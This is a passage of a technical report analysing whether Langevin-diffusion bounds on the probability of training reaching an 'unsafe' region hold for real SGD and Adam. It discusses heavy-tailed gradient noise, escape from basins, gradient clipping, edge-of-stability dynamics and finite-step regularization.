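Equal noise in every direction corresponds to γ = 0, which recovers Oberman's $\kappa^{d/2}$. At κ = 100, the widest cone for which the limit is useful grows from about 6 degrees with equal noise to about 18 degrees with γ = 1.5 and about 56 degrees with γ = 1.08. Minibatch noise therefore gives a better guarantee than Langevin noise on this one point, provided a single exponent describes the whole network. That is not always the case, since Zhang and colleagues found that in a network with several hidden layers, the fitted exponent fell from layer to layer toward the output.

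## Heavy tails in gradients and in parameters

Langevin dynamics has Gaussian noise, which almost never takes extreme values. Many researchers argue that the noise in neural network training instead has heavy tails, meaning that the probability of a value above $x$ falls only as a power, $x^{-\alpha}$, where α is the tail index. At α = 2, a value 100 times the typical size occurs about once in 10,000 draws, whereas a Gaussian exceeds 100 standard deviations with a probability of about $e^{-5000}$. A power law with α of 2 or less has infinite variance.

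Some papers claim that the gradient noise at a given θ has heavy tails, while others claim that the parameters SGD reaches after many steps do. Heavy-tailed gradient noise gives the parameters heavy tails too, unless something limits the size of the steps. But the parameters can have heavy tails even when the gradient noise is bounded.

### Measurements on image networks

In *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019) measured gradient noise in fully connected networks of 2 to 10 layers and in AlexNet, a convolutional network. They proposed that this noise follows an α-stable distribution. Sums of many independent terms tend to distributions of this kind when the terms have infinite variance. The Gaussian is the special case α = 2, and all other α-stable distributions have power-law tails.

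Their estimator uses the fact that a sum of $n$ independent draws from an α-stable distribution is typically $n^{1/\alpha}$ times as large as one draw. They pooled the noise in every parameter from every minibatch, split the numbers into groups of size $K_1$, and calculated

$$\frac{1}{\hat\alpha} = \frac{\text{mean of } \log|\text{group sum}| \;-\; \text{mean of } \log|\text{single value}|}{\log K_1}.$$

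On CIFAR-10, the estimate was 1.1 to 1.2 for the fully connected networks and 1.0 to 1.1 for AlexNet once it was wide enough to perform well. Larger minibatches barely changed the estimates, although by the central limit theorem they would bring finite-variance noise closer to a Gaussian.

Wang, Oh and Rhee (2021), in *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-Tailed Noise*, reached the opposite conclusion for similar tasks. They used four methods, because no single tail estimator is reliable. Quantile plots put the tails between those of a normal and a lognormal distribution, and so lighter than any power law. The mean residual life, which is the average amount by which values above a threshold exceed it, fell as the threshold rose, while for a heavy tail it would grow without limit. The other two methods, Hill plots and a fitting procedure called PLFIT, assume a power law and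 return an index whether or not there is one. PLFIT gave these values:

| Data and network | Start of training | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images, some mislabelled; LeNet | 14.3 | 14.2 | 16.5 |
| SVHN; VGG-11 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10; VGG-11 | 9.2 | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 with augmentation; VGG-11 | 16.2 | 16.2 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100 with augmentation; VGG-16 | 35.1 | 14.4 | 5.35 |

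Even the lowest of these is far above 2. Wang and colleagues also cite Panigrahi and colleagues, who used experiments in 2019 to dispute that the noise in ResNet, another image network, is non-Gaussian.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues gives indirect evidence for the same conclusion. They multiplied the minibatch noise by random numbers with a tail index of 1.4 and trained VGG-11 on SVHN. Average test accuracy fell from 85.9% to 38.9%, even though they cut the learning rate to a tenth and capped the size of the weights. If natural gradient noise had an index near 1.1, ordinary SGD should have had similar trouble, but it didn't.

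### Why the estimates disagree

The 2019 estimator assumes that the pooled values are independent draws from one α-stable distribution. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021), which studies a reinforcement-learning algorithm, calls this a strong assumption and adds measurements based on the length of the whole gradient.

Gaussian noise can produce a low estimate if it breaks the assumption. Suppose every parameter in a group has the same Gaussian noise value. The group sum is then $K_1$ times that value, the numerator is $\log K_1$, and the estimate is exactly 1. Real gradients are partly correlated in this way. ReLU outputs are never negative, so on any one example, the gradients for all the weights from a hidden ReLU layer into a given neuron have the same sign.

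Unequal noise sizes have a similar effect. For a million-parameter network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 500, the estimator uses 100 million numbers in groups of about 10,000. If the noise is independent and Gaussian but 100 times as large in a tenth of the parameters as in the rest, the estimated tail index is about 1.2.

Neither effect depends on batch size, because averaging over more examples shrinks all the variances and covariances by the same factor. The lack of change with batch size is therefore poor evidence against Gaussian noise.

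*Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) examines AlexNet's parameters individually rather than pooling them. A standard normality test found no departure from a Gaussian for most parameters, but a small share failed. The examples that passed had an estimated index of 2.

Pooling over time is also misleading, because noise that is Gaussian at each step but changes in size during training looks heavy-tailed when all the steps go into one histogram. Şimşekli, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues corrected a figure that had this problem in a longer version of their paper, *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). In the new figure, AlexNet's noise looks roughly Gaussian at the first iteration and heavy-tailed at the last. They also tested whether sums of the noise keep the same index, as they should for an α-stable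 distribution. The networks trained on MNIST passed, but some trained on CIFAR-10 narrowly failed, and some of their hidden layers were far off.

For image networks, the evidence for infinite-variance gradient noise is weak.

### Measurements on language models

Language data might be different, because rare words produce rare and unusual gradients. Two papers from 2026 report heavy tails:

- *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) pretrained nanoGPT, a small language model, on web text. Quantile plots for randomly chosen parameters departed from a Gaussian in the direction of heavy tails, and the noise grew in line with the gradient.
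- *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured the length of the gradient error while fine-tuning the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with batches of four. A fitted stable distribution closely reproduced the histograms.

Language-model gradients probably take extreme values more often than a Gaussian would. But a good fit to a stable distribution doesn't rule out a lognormal one, and batches of four are too small to rely on the central limit theorem. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* also estimates a tail index, but with the 2019 estimator, which can give a low value even for Gaussian noise.

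### Heavy-tailed parameters from bounded noise

The parameters can acquire heavy tails even if no single gradient is extreme, because the curvature varies from one minibatch to the next. Suppose θ is a single number, and each minibatch loss is a bowl with its own curvature $a$ and its own minimum. One SGD step is then

$$\theta' = (1-\eta a)\,\theta + b,$$

where $b$ is a small random shift that depends on where that minibatch's minimum lies. The noise is multiplicative, meaning that the random factor 1 − ηa multiplies the current position.

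Let ηa be 3 in a fifth of steps and 1/2 in the others, and let b be an independent shift between −1 and 1 with mean zero. The average of ηa is 1, so a step with the average curvature would land exactly on the minimum. But a step with ηa = 3 multiplies θ by −2, doubling its distance from the minimum, while the other steps halve it. Halvings are four times as common as doublings, so the distribution of θ still converges.

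A theorem that Harry Kesten proved in 1973 gives the tail index as the positive power α at which the average of $|1-\eta a|^\alpha$ equals 1. Here the condition is

$$0.2\cdot 2^{\alpha} + 0.8\cdot 2^{-\alpha} = 1,$$

and the solution is α = 2. Part of the reason is easy to see. A run of $k$ doublings has probability $0.2^k$ and multiplies the distance by $2^k$, which by itself produces a power law with index 2.3. Longer sequences that include some halvings bring the index down to 2. The variance is infinite at this index. If training starts at the minimum, the variance grows by the variance of $b$ at every step and never levels off.

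But the gradient noise in this example is bounded at any fixed θ, so measuring it there would show no heavy tail. Gradients collected over the whole run would have a heavy tail, because they grow with θ.

The result is very sensitive to the learning rate. Cutting the learning rate by a quarter raises the index from 2 to about 7. Halving it makes the multipliers −1/2 and 3/4, so every step shrinks the distance to the minimum, and θ stays within 4 of the minimum if it starts there. The power law requires some minibatches with ηa above 2.

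### A diffusion with heavy tails

Şimşekli and colleagues argued that heavy tails call for replacing Brownian motion with a process that jumps. Jiao and Keller-Ressel (2024), in *Emergence of heavy tails in homogenized stochastic gradient descent*, show that this isn't necessary for the parameters. They study linear regression with a diffusion called homogenized SGD, which is driven by ordinary Brownian motion but has a noise covariance proportional to the current loss times the Hessian. As the parameters move away from the minimum, the loss rises, so the noise gets stronger. Without a penalty on the weights, their upper bound on the tail index of the parameters is

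$$\alpha \;\le\; 1 + \frac{2B}{\eta L},$$

where $B$ is the batch size and $L$ the sharpness. For a batch of one and ηL = 1, the index is at most 3. For a batch of 128 it is at most 257, which is a power law only in name. They report that their bounds are usually close to the index measured for SGD itself. For a batch of one, their lower bound is smaller by the sum of all the other curvatures divided by the largest, so the two bounds are close only if one direction dominates.

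With a single parameter, the formula for the stationary density from the discussion of unequal noise shows where this comes from. Inserting the noise variance 2JL/B gives

$$\mu(\theta) \;\propto\; J(\theta)^{-(1+B/(\eta L))}.$$

This diffusion's density falls as a power of the loss, whereas the Gibbs density falls exponentially. The density in U relative to that at the minimum therefore depends on the ratio of the two losses, rather than on their difference as in the Gibbs case. Suppose the loss in U is ten times the minimum, the batch size is 128 and ηL = 1. Langevin dynamics with the noise level found at the minimum would give a relative density of $e^{-1152}$, while this diffusion gives $10^{-129}$, or about $e^{-297}$. That is still negligible, but with a batch size of one it would be 1/100.

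A guarantee can lose its exponential form even without jumps or extreme gradients at a fixed θ. Large batches and small learning rates keep this weakening small in practice, at least in linear regression.

### Escape by jumping

Heavy-tailed gradient noise is a bigger problem for an energy barrier, because a single step can carry the parameters past it. Şimşekli and colleagues model this by replacing the Brownian term of the Langevin equation with ε times an α-stable Lévy process. Such a process is a random path like Brownian motion, except that for α below 2 it makes sudden jumps whose sizes follow a power law. For one parameter and small ε, the average time to get a distance $w$ away from a minimum is

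$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\frac{w}{\varepsilon}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The formula for the average escape time doesn't include the height of the barrier. With α = 1.5, $w$ = 1 and ε = 0.01, it gives 750 units of diffusion time. For Langevin dynamics with σ = 0.01 in a bowl of curvature 1, Kramers' law gives a time of order $e^{10{,}000}$. Making the bowl twice as deep at the same width would square the Langevin time but leave the heavy-tailed time essentially unchanged. Halving ε would multiply the heavy-tailed time by only 2.8.

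The long-run share of time in each basin also changes. For two basins separated by a pass, the ratio of these shares in the low-noise limit equals the ratio of the distances from each minimum to the pass, raised to the power α. If the unsafe minimum is three times as far from the pass as the safe one, then at α = 1.5 the parameters spend about 5.2 times as long in the unsafe basin, even if its loss is much higher.

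In higher dimensions, when the noise has different tail indices in different directions and ε is small, the smallest index sets the escape rate. Even if the noise in most of a network's parameters is Gaussian, training could still escape quickly through a few parameters with heavy-tailed noise.

An index above 2 doesn't restore exponential protection either. Wang and colleagues analyse SGD without taking a continuous-time limit, and allow any index above 1. If the size of each update isn't capped, the number of steps needed to escape grows as $(1/\eta)^\alpha$. Ignoring constant factors, at η = 0.001 this is about 4,000 steps for α = 1.2 and $10^{15}$ for α = 5. An index of 5 would make escape very unlikely in any real training run, but it would not justify an escape probability as small as $e^{-1000}$.

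With a finite variance, a rare jump across the barrier is also the kind of event that a small weak error can't exclude.

### Bounded noise and gradient clipping

A finite dataset has a finite number of minibatches, so the gradient noise at any fixed θ is bounded. A power law can therefore describe the noise only up to some size, and training can cross a barrier in a single step only if the largest possible step is long enough.

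Developers often use gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a threshold $c$ to length $c$ and keeps its direction. A plain SGD step with learning rate $\eta$ can then be no longer than $\eta c$. With $c = 1$ and $\eta = 0.001$, covering a distance of 1 takes at least a thousand steps.

Wang and colleagues worked out how such a limit changes the escape time when the noise is heavy-tailed. If no step can be longer than $s$ and the edge of the basin is a distance $w$ from the minimum, escape takes at least $l = \lceil w/s \rceil$ large steps (the brackets mean rounding up). The typical escape time then grows as

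$$(1/\eta)^{\,1+(\alpha-1)\,l}.$$

In a one-dimensional test with α = 1.2, they compared no clipping with clipping limits that made escape require two and three large steps. The predicted powers were 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, and the average escape times over 20 runs closely matched these predictions.

This is still a power law, because the theorem keeps the maximum step $s$ fixed as η shrinks. With the usual kind of clipping, $s$ is ηc and shrinks as well, so the number of large steps needed grows like 1/η and exponential protection returns. For a one-dimensional bowl of curvature $a$, this follows from the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a standard bound on sums of bounded random terms. Suppose the gradient noise averages zero at every θ and never exceeds $G$ in size. After a long run with ηa below 1, the probability that the excess loss is at least Δ is at most

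$$2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(2-\eta a)\,\Delta}{\eta\, G^2}\Big).$$

For small ηa, this bound is nearly the Gibbs factor with the noise variance replaced by the square of the largest noise. It requires neither Gaussian noise nor a diffusion approximation, but its exponent is smaller in magnitude. If the largest noise is ten times the standard deviation, a Gibbs factor of $e^{-1000}$ becomes a bound of about $2e^{-10}$.

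Clipping also removes the heavy tail in the multiplicative example. If no step is longer than 10, a run that starts at the minimum always stays within 7 of it.

However, clipping changes what the algorithm minimizes. Suppose that at a minimum of J, one minibatch in a hundred has a gradient of 99 and the others have a gradient of −1. The average is zero, so plain SGD doesn't drift on average. Clipping at 10 changes the average to −0.89, and the parameters move away from the minimum, as if the rare minibatches had about a tenth of their weight. The bound above assumes zero-mean noise, so it doesn't cover this drift. If the examples that expose unsafe behaviour are rare and have large gradients, clipping weakens the signal that the energy gap depends on.

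Clipping can also change which basin SGD spends most of its time in. Wang and colleagues prove that, under conditions on how the basins connect, SGD with heavy-tailed noise and a fixed maximum step spends almost all its time in the basins that take the most large steps to leave. They present this as an advantage, because wide basins tend to contain models that do better on new data. In their image experiments, adding artificial heavy-tailed noise with clipping improved accuracy, from 85.9% to 88.4% on SVHN. But the theorem applies regardless of what the basins contain, so if the widest basin is unsafe, the parameters spend almost all their time there.

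### Heavy tails and the gap between Adam and SGD

Adam usually trains language models much better than SGD does, and heavy-tailed noise once looked like a good explanation. Work from 2020 found heavy-tailed gradient noise in transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and nearly Gaussian noise in convolutional networks, where SGD does well. An extreme gradient makes SGD take a very large step, while Adam's rescaling limits the step's size.

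Kunstner and colleagues tested this in 2023 by removing the noise. According to *Is your batch size the problem?* (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025), Adam still outperformed SGD when each step used the full dataset, and its advantage grew as the noise vanished.

Srećković and colleagues then looked for conditions in which SGD does well. They trained a 160-million-parameter language model on 1.3 billion tokens with batches of 64, 256 and 1,024 sequences, and tuned the learning rate and momentum for both SGD and Adam. SGD with momentum matched Adam at the smallest batch size and fell further behind as the batches grew. It beat Adam on a 410-million-parameter model with batches of 8 and a one-billion-parameter model with batches of 16.

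If heavy-tailed noise were the main cause, the pattern should be the reverse, since small batches have the most noise. Clipping doesn't explain the result either. Most of the runs used clipping, but without it small-batch SGD did equally well, while large-batch SGD diverged. Clipping also occurred more often with large batches.

SGD does worse with large batches partly because a fixed number of tokens then allows fewer steps. When Srećković and colleagues trained for longer, SGD caught up with Adam, so it had mainly been slow. They explain the difference using a simpler relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate. When noise dominates, the sign is right only slightly more than half the time, and a larger batch makes it more reliable. The average step toward lower loss then grows like $\sqrt{B}$, where $B$ is the batch size, so a batch four times as large doubles it.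 The average SGD step is $-\eta\nabla J$ at every batch size. This argument works with Gaussian noise, and their simulations of simple quadratic losses showed the same pattern.

Another hypothesis involves a heavy tail in the data. Some tokens are far rarer than others, and SGD learns the rare ones slowly. Srećković and colleagues confirmed that large-batch SGD lags most on rare tokens, but their small-batch runs showed no such lag, even though the data was just as imbalanced.

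Adam may still cope better with extreme gradients when they occur, although theorists have not proved this for AdamW, the version with weight decay that most developers use. *Open Problem* (2026) describes a proof that sign-based optimizers achieve the best possible rate when the noise has a finite $p$-th moment, for $p$ between 1 and 2. After $T$ steps the gradient is of order $T^{-(p-1)/(3p-2)}$, which is $T^{-1/4}$ for finite variance and $T^{-1/8}$ at $p$ = 1.2. The open problem of the title is whether AdamW has a comparable guarantee, and the paper cites a result that heavy-tailed noise can make Adam converge more slowly.

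## Large learning rates and the edge of stability

In Langevin dynamics the pull toward a minimum acts continuously and never overshoots, whereas an SGD step can overshoot because the whole step follows the gradient at its starting point. Practitioners tend to choose learning rates high enough for overshooting to matter. In the steepest directions, it can remove nearly all the protection that an energy gap provides.

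### The exact variance in a bowl

SGD's long-run variance in the one-dimensional bowl discussed earlier follows from a short calculation. With curvature λ and gradient noise ξ of constant variance $s^2$, one step is

$$\theta' = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta - \eta\,\xi.$$

The noise is independent of θ, so a step turns the variance $V$ of θ over many runs into $(1-\eta\lambda)^2V + \eta^2s^2$. At equilibrium the step leaves $V$ unchanged, which gives

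$$V = \frac{\eta^2 s^2}{1-(1-\eta\lambda)^2} = \frac{\eta s^2}{\lambda(2-\eta\lambda)}.$$

This is 2/(2 − ηλ) times the diffusion's variance. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and U begins six of the diffusion's standard deviations from the minimum:

| | Variance, relative to the diffusion | Density at the edge of U, relative to the minimum | Share of runs at least that far out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 1 | $e^{-18}$ | 2 in a billion |
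| SGD, ηλ = 0.1 | 1.05 | $e^{-17.1}$ | 5 in a billion |
| SGD, ηλ = 1 | 2 | $e^{-9}$ | 2 in 100,000 |
| SGD, ηλ = 1.9 | 20 | $e^{-0.9}$ | 18% |

In terms of the energy gap, the density at an excess loss of Δ is lower than at the minimum by a factor of

$$e^{-(2-\eta\lambda)\Delta/(\eta s^2)},$$

where the diffusion has 2 in place of 2 − ηλ. As ηλ approaches 2, the exponent goes to zero for any fixed Δ. Above 2, every step carries θ farther from the minimum on average, and there is no stationary distribution. Li, Shen and colleagues ran SGD at a quadratic minimum with a learning rate of 2.1, just past this limit. SGD escaped, but the first- and second-order diffusions both stayed near the minimum.

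### Sharpness rises to meet the limit

The curvature of a neural network's loss changes as the parameters move. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked the sharpness during full-batch gradient descent, which has no gradient noise. While the sharpness was below 2/η, it almost always rose. They call this progressive sharpening and don't know why it happens.

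In one experiment, they trained a small fully connected network on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 at η = 0.01, so the limit 2/η was 200. Once the sharpness passed 200, the parameters swung back and forth along the steepest direction, and the swings grew, just as in a bowl with ηλ above 2. The loss spiked about 215 steps later, but the run didn't diverge. In this and their other networks, training then entered a regime called the edge of stability, where the sharpness hovered at or just above 2/η while the loss went up and down over short periods and fell over long ones.

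*The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) found the same plateau in a three-layer network at η = 0.5, where the sharpness levelled off near 4.

Lowering the learning rate η raises the limit on sharpness, and the sharpness can then rise to the new limit. When Cohen, Kaur and colleagues cut η from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately began to climb and didn't stop until it reached that limit. A low enough learning rate avoids the edge completely but slows training. The small network needed 3,700 steps instead of 1,000. For a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 with practically infinitesimal steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so avoiding the edge would require η below about 0.0009. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues consider such step sizes completely unreasonable for standard networks on this dataset.

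Sharpening is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually drops at the end of training. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that sharpening happens only if the sharpness starts below the level where it would stabilize and the effective learning rate allows it to increase.

### Adam's limit

Adam has a similar limit, but on the preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after Adam's coordinate-by-coordinate rescaling. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, found that in full-batch training it levels off near

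$$\frac{2+2\beta_1}{(1-\beta_1)\,\eta},$$

which is 38/η at the usual β₁ = 0.9. This is much higher than 2/η because Adam averages successive gradients, and gradients from opposite sides of a valley partly cancel.

They saw the plateau in several kinds of image network and with eight adaptive optimizers, including AdamW. In minibatch training of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large image dataset, the preconditioned sharpness almost reached the limit at the largest of three batch sizes and stayed lower at the other two. In a translation model trained with batches of 10,240, the preconditioned sharpness fell with the limit as the learning rate rose during warmup.

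Under full-batch gradient descent, the edge of stability at least caps the raw sharpness, but Adam can avoid this cap. When the preconditioned sharpness crosses the stability limit, the parameters oscillate and produce large gradients. These gradients increase Adam's running average of squared gradients, which shortens its steps. The shorter steps end the instability while the parameters are still in the steep region, and the raw sharpness keeps rising. At larger learning rates, the oscillations sometimes push the parameters into a flatter region instead. At the same training speed, Adam ended at much sharper solutions than gradient descent with momentum.

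*A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests that the higher limit and the adjustable rescaling may explain why Adam is so forgiving. However, *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) shows in a one-dimensional test that the loss still spikes when the curvature, adjusted for Adam's rescaling and momentum, exceeds 2/η. Stable Adam training therefore does not guarantee that the curvature stays below the constant $L$ in Oberman's theorem.

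### Why runs at the edge don't diverge

In a quadratic bowl, a run past the limit would diverge. What prevents this in a network is that the sharpness $S$ varies from place to place. Let the parameters swing a distance $x$ to either side of an average position $\bar\theta$, along the steepest direction $u$. Expanding the gradient gives

$$\nabla J(\bar\theta + xu) \approx \nabla J(\bar\theta) + xS\,u + \tfrac12 x^2\,\nabla S.$$

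The middle term changes sign as the parameters swing from one side to the other, so it averages out. The last term has the same sign on both sides, so every step also pushes the parameters toward lower sharpness. This push grows with the square of the swing's size and continues until the sharpness drops below 2/η and the swings die down.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, derive an equation for the average path, which they call the central flow. With one direction at the edge, it is

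$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla J - \tfrac12\rho\,\nabla S, \qquad \rho = \frac{2\,\langle \nabla S, -\nabla J\rangle}{\|\nabla S\|^2},$$

where ρ is the average of $x^2$. This is the only value of ρ that keeps the sharpness constant when descent on J would otherwise raise it. Substituting it removes the component of −∇J along ∇S, so the parameters descend only in directions that leave the sharpness unchanged.

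The derivation is informal, but its predictions are accurate. For a vision transformer, the central flow stayed close to the path of gradient descent over thousands of steps and predicted the size of the swings, while ordinary gradient flow drifted away from that path.

These swings occur even in full-batch training, which has no gradient noise. Σ is then zero, so the matched Langevin noise level is also zero, and the diffusion reduces to gradient flow, which predicts neither the swings nor the path. Cohen, Damian and colleagues conclude that diffusion models of SGD can't be accurate at every setting. The size of the swings depends on how the sharpness changes from place to place, which is a third derivative of the loss. A bound based only on the energy gap, $m$ and $L$ doesn't account for it. Central flows don't yet provide a replacement, since they cover only full-batch training.

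### Minibatches can lower the limit

With minibatches, SGD can become unstable well before the full-batch sharpness reaches 2/η, because the curvature differs between batches. Let a minibatch's curvature $h$ have mean λ and variance $v^2$, independent of the noise ξ. A step now multiplies θ by 1 − ηh, and the long-run variance becomes

$$V = \frac{\eta s^2}{2\lambda - \eta(\lambda^2+v^2)}.$$

The variance is finite only if η(λ² + v²) is less than 2λ. Even when ηλ is only 0.1, the variance is 6.7 times the diffusion's if the standard deviation of $h$ is four times its mean. A low measured full-batch sharpness is therefore not enough to show that the diffusion is accurate.

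Averaging over $B$ examples makes $v^2$ proportional to $1/B$. If this variation dominates, the limit applies to $\eta/B$ rather than $\eta$, so reducing the batch size can destabilize a run even if the learning rate stays the same.

The limit is also the point where Kesten's tail index equals 2, since both conditions require the average of $(1-\eta h)^2$ to be 1. In the quadratic model, SGD just below this limit has power-law tails barely light enough for a finite variance.

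Typical runs can still converge beyond the limit. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with η = 1, where half of the minibatches have curvature 1 and the other half 3. Each step multiplies θ by 0 or −2. Every run eventually reaches zero, but the average of θ² doubles at each step because θ is very large in the few runs that have not yet reached zero. A test of typical runs would miss these rare, large deviations, which a safety bound is meant to cover.

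Cohen, Kaur and colleagues report that in minibatch training the full-batch sharpness doesn't level off at a fixed value, though larger learning rates and smaller batches keep it lower. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) credits Andreyev and Beneventano with identifying a better quantity, batch sharpness, which measures curvature along the directions of the minibatch gradients. In their experiments, mostly with ResNets on small images, it stayed close to 2/η.

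### Evidence from language models

In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 AdamW runs of models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation, added a penalty to cancel any negative curvature, and simulated training at several learning rates. At many checkpoints the simulation began to diverge near the learning rate in use. In one example it stayed bounded at 0.8 and 1.0 times that rate but diverged at 1.2 times. With an excessive peak rate of 0.04, the highest stable learning rate averaged about a tenth of the actual rate, and the final loss was worse.

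Meterez and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model on 3 billion tokens with batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences, and varied the learning rate η and the batch size B in their simulations. Halving the learning rate always made the simulation stable, so every run was within a factor of two of the stability limit. The limit depended on η/B at batch sizes of 1 and 64, and on η alone at 1,024.

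The two groups disagree about small batches. Cai and colleagues found that the edge of stability disappeared below a threshold batch size. Meterez and colleagues reply that those simulations lasted at most 50 steps, and that 50 small batches contain too little data for a slow instability to show. Their own simulations ran for up to a tenth of the training budget, so their explanation is plausible, but they tested only one model size.

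Both groups also found negative curvature. Cai and colleagues report that after warm-up the most negative eigenvalue was at most a tenth the size of the largest positive one. Meterez and colleagues found negative eigenvalues as large as the positive ones at a batch size of 64, and larger at 1,024. They suspect the cause is nearly dead neurons, where Adam's rescaling magnifies the curvature. By either measurement, the loss isn't convex along the training path, let alone strongly convex.

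### The step-size condition in Langevin theorems

Oberman's bound for discrete steps requires η to be at most of order 1/L. In a quadratic bowl, the exact point of failure is ηλ = 1. The variance of Langevin Monte Carlo exceeds the Gibbs variance by the same factor as before, 2/(2 − ηλ), and once that factor reaches 2, the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions is infinite. One direction this steep is enough to make it infinite, even if all the others are nearly flat. Full-batch gradient descent at the edge of stability is above this threshold, with ηλ near 2 in its steepest direction.

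A developer can't fix this by measuring the curvature at the start and setting η accordingly. For the VGG network, a starting sharpness of 6.3 would give η = 1/6.3, or about 0.16. The edge would then be at a sharpness of about 12.6, twice what the condition allows, and progressive sharpening would tend to raise the sharpness to that level. To satisfy the condition throughout training, η would have to be below about 0.00045, so one unit of diffusion time would take more than 2,200 steps. The theorem also needs $L$ to bound the curvature everywhere, including regions that no run reaches.

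### The penalty that finite steps add

Finite steps also change what gradient descent minimizes, even far below the edge. If θ follows gradient flow for a time η, the gradient changes along the way, and θ ends near

$$\theta - \eta\nabla J + \frac{\eta^2}{2}H\nabla J.$$

A gradient-descent step has no final term. To reproduce the step, the flow needs an extra drift of $-\frac{\eta}{2}H\nabla J$. Since the gradient of $\|\nabla J\|^2$ is $2H\nabla J$, this amounts to descending a modified loss,

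$$J + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\|\nabla J\|^2.$$

Barrett and Dherin derived this penalty in 2020. In a quadratic bowl, it is ηλ/2 times the excess loss, or 5% of it at ηλ = 0.1. The penalty is zero at every minimum, so it doesn't make one minimum better than another.

Smith and colleagues derived a minibatch version in 2021. For small learning rates, the average path of SGD over one pass through shuffled data follows gradient flow on J plus η/4 times the average squared length of the minibatch gradients. That average equals $\|\nabla J\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma$, so SGD also favours places with little gradient noise. Two minima with the same loss can therefore have different penalties.

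This limits Oberman's argument that training can't steer toward a hidden objective because its path depends on the data only through J. He makes the claim for continuous time and acknowledges that finite steps add regularizers. The full-batch penalty is calculated from J, so it introduces no objective independent of J. But the penalty can differ between two models with equal J if their gradients differ, which undermines an estimate of U's probability based on the loss alone. With minibatches, the penalty also depends on tr Σ, which J doesn't determine.

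Cohen, Damian and colleagues found that adding the full-batch penalty to gradient flow slightly improved its predictions below the edge of stability, but the penalized flow failed at the edge. In the bowl with ηλ = 1.9, the penalized flow shrinks the distance to the minimum by more than 97% in the time of one step, while gradient descent shrinks it by 10% and lands on the other side of the minimum.

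Adding the penalty to the SGD diffusion gives a variance of ηs²/(λ(2 + ηλ)). At ηλ = 1.9, this is about half the ordinary diffusion's variance, while SGD's variance is 20 times the ordinary diffusion's. The correction therefore makes U look safer as the real risk rises. It can also turn a maximum of the loss into a minimum. If the curvature is −1 and η = 2.1, the loss near the maximum is −0.5θ² and the penalty is 0.525θ², so their sum has a minimum there. Li, Shen and colleagues observed this kind of failure at a saddle point, which SGD left quickly but the second-order diffusion did not.

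### Smaller steps late in training

Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining, and often fine-tune with small steps. Oberman's assumption of strong convexity is meant for these phases, so the edge of stability may matter less then than earlier in training.

Cai and colleagues found that runs could leave the edge of stability when the learning rate fell. After some drops, the sharpness rose until the run was back at the edge, but after a large enough drop the run never returned to it. Meterez and colleagues also saw runs leave the edge as the learning rate decayed, and then saw the curvature start to grow again.

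When the learning rate decayed, their quadratic approximation also became much more accurate late in training. They built a convex quadratic from a checkpoint and trained on it in place of the real loss. A quadratic built 90% of the way through the run predicted the fall in the real loss to within 10% for most or all of the remaining steps. One built halfway through stayed that accurate for less than 2% of training. With a constant learning rate, the approximation remained poor even late in training.

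Fine-tuning could be well inside the small-step regime. If pretraining was at ηλ = 2 in the steepest direction and fine-tuning cuts the learning rate by a factor of 20, ηλ starts at 0.1. Without much variation between minibatches, SGD's variance is then only about 5% above the diffusion's. The sharpness would have to rise twentyfold to reach the edge again. The chi-squared error may also be small, because few directions are steep. If 1,000 directions have ηλ = 0.1 and the others are almost flat, log(1 + χ²) for Langevin Monte Carlo settles at about 1.4. However, these experiments were on pretraining, and the loss on fine-tuning data may have a different curvature.

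A lower learning rate makes the diffusion approximation more accurate, but for the same number of steps it leaves the run farther from the stationary distribution that the bound describes. At ηL = 0.1, the burn-in of about 10/$m$ from a fixed checkpoint takes 100κ steps. OLMo's 13,466 steps of supervised fine-tuning would be enough only if κ were below about 135. At the largest permitted step, that limit is about 1,300.

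Smaller steps don't make the loss convex either. Cai and colleagues found negative curvature across batch sizes and learning-rate schedules, and in directions of negative curvature the plain quadratic approximation diverges at every learning rate. Meterez and colleagues have a convex quadratic only because they left out the part of the Hessian that can be negative.

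## Momentum and Adam's rescaling of the gradient

SGD with momentum and Adam both use past gradients in each update, which Langevin dynamics doesn't, and Adam also rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately. At small learning rates, momentum affects a Langevin guarantee about as much as a higher learning rate would. Adam's rescaling affects the guarantee more, because it changes the distribution that the parameters settle into.

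### Momentum as a velocity

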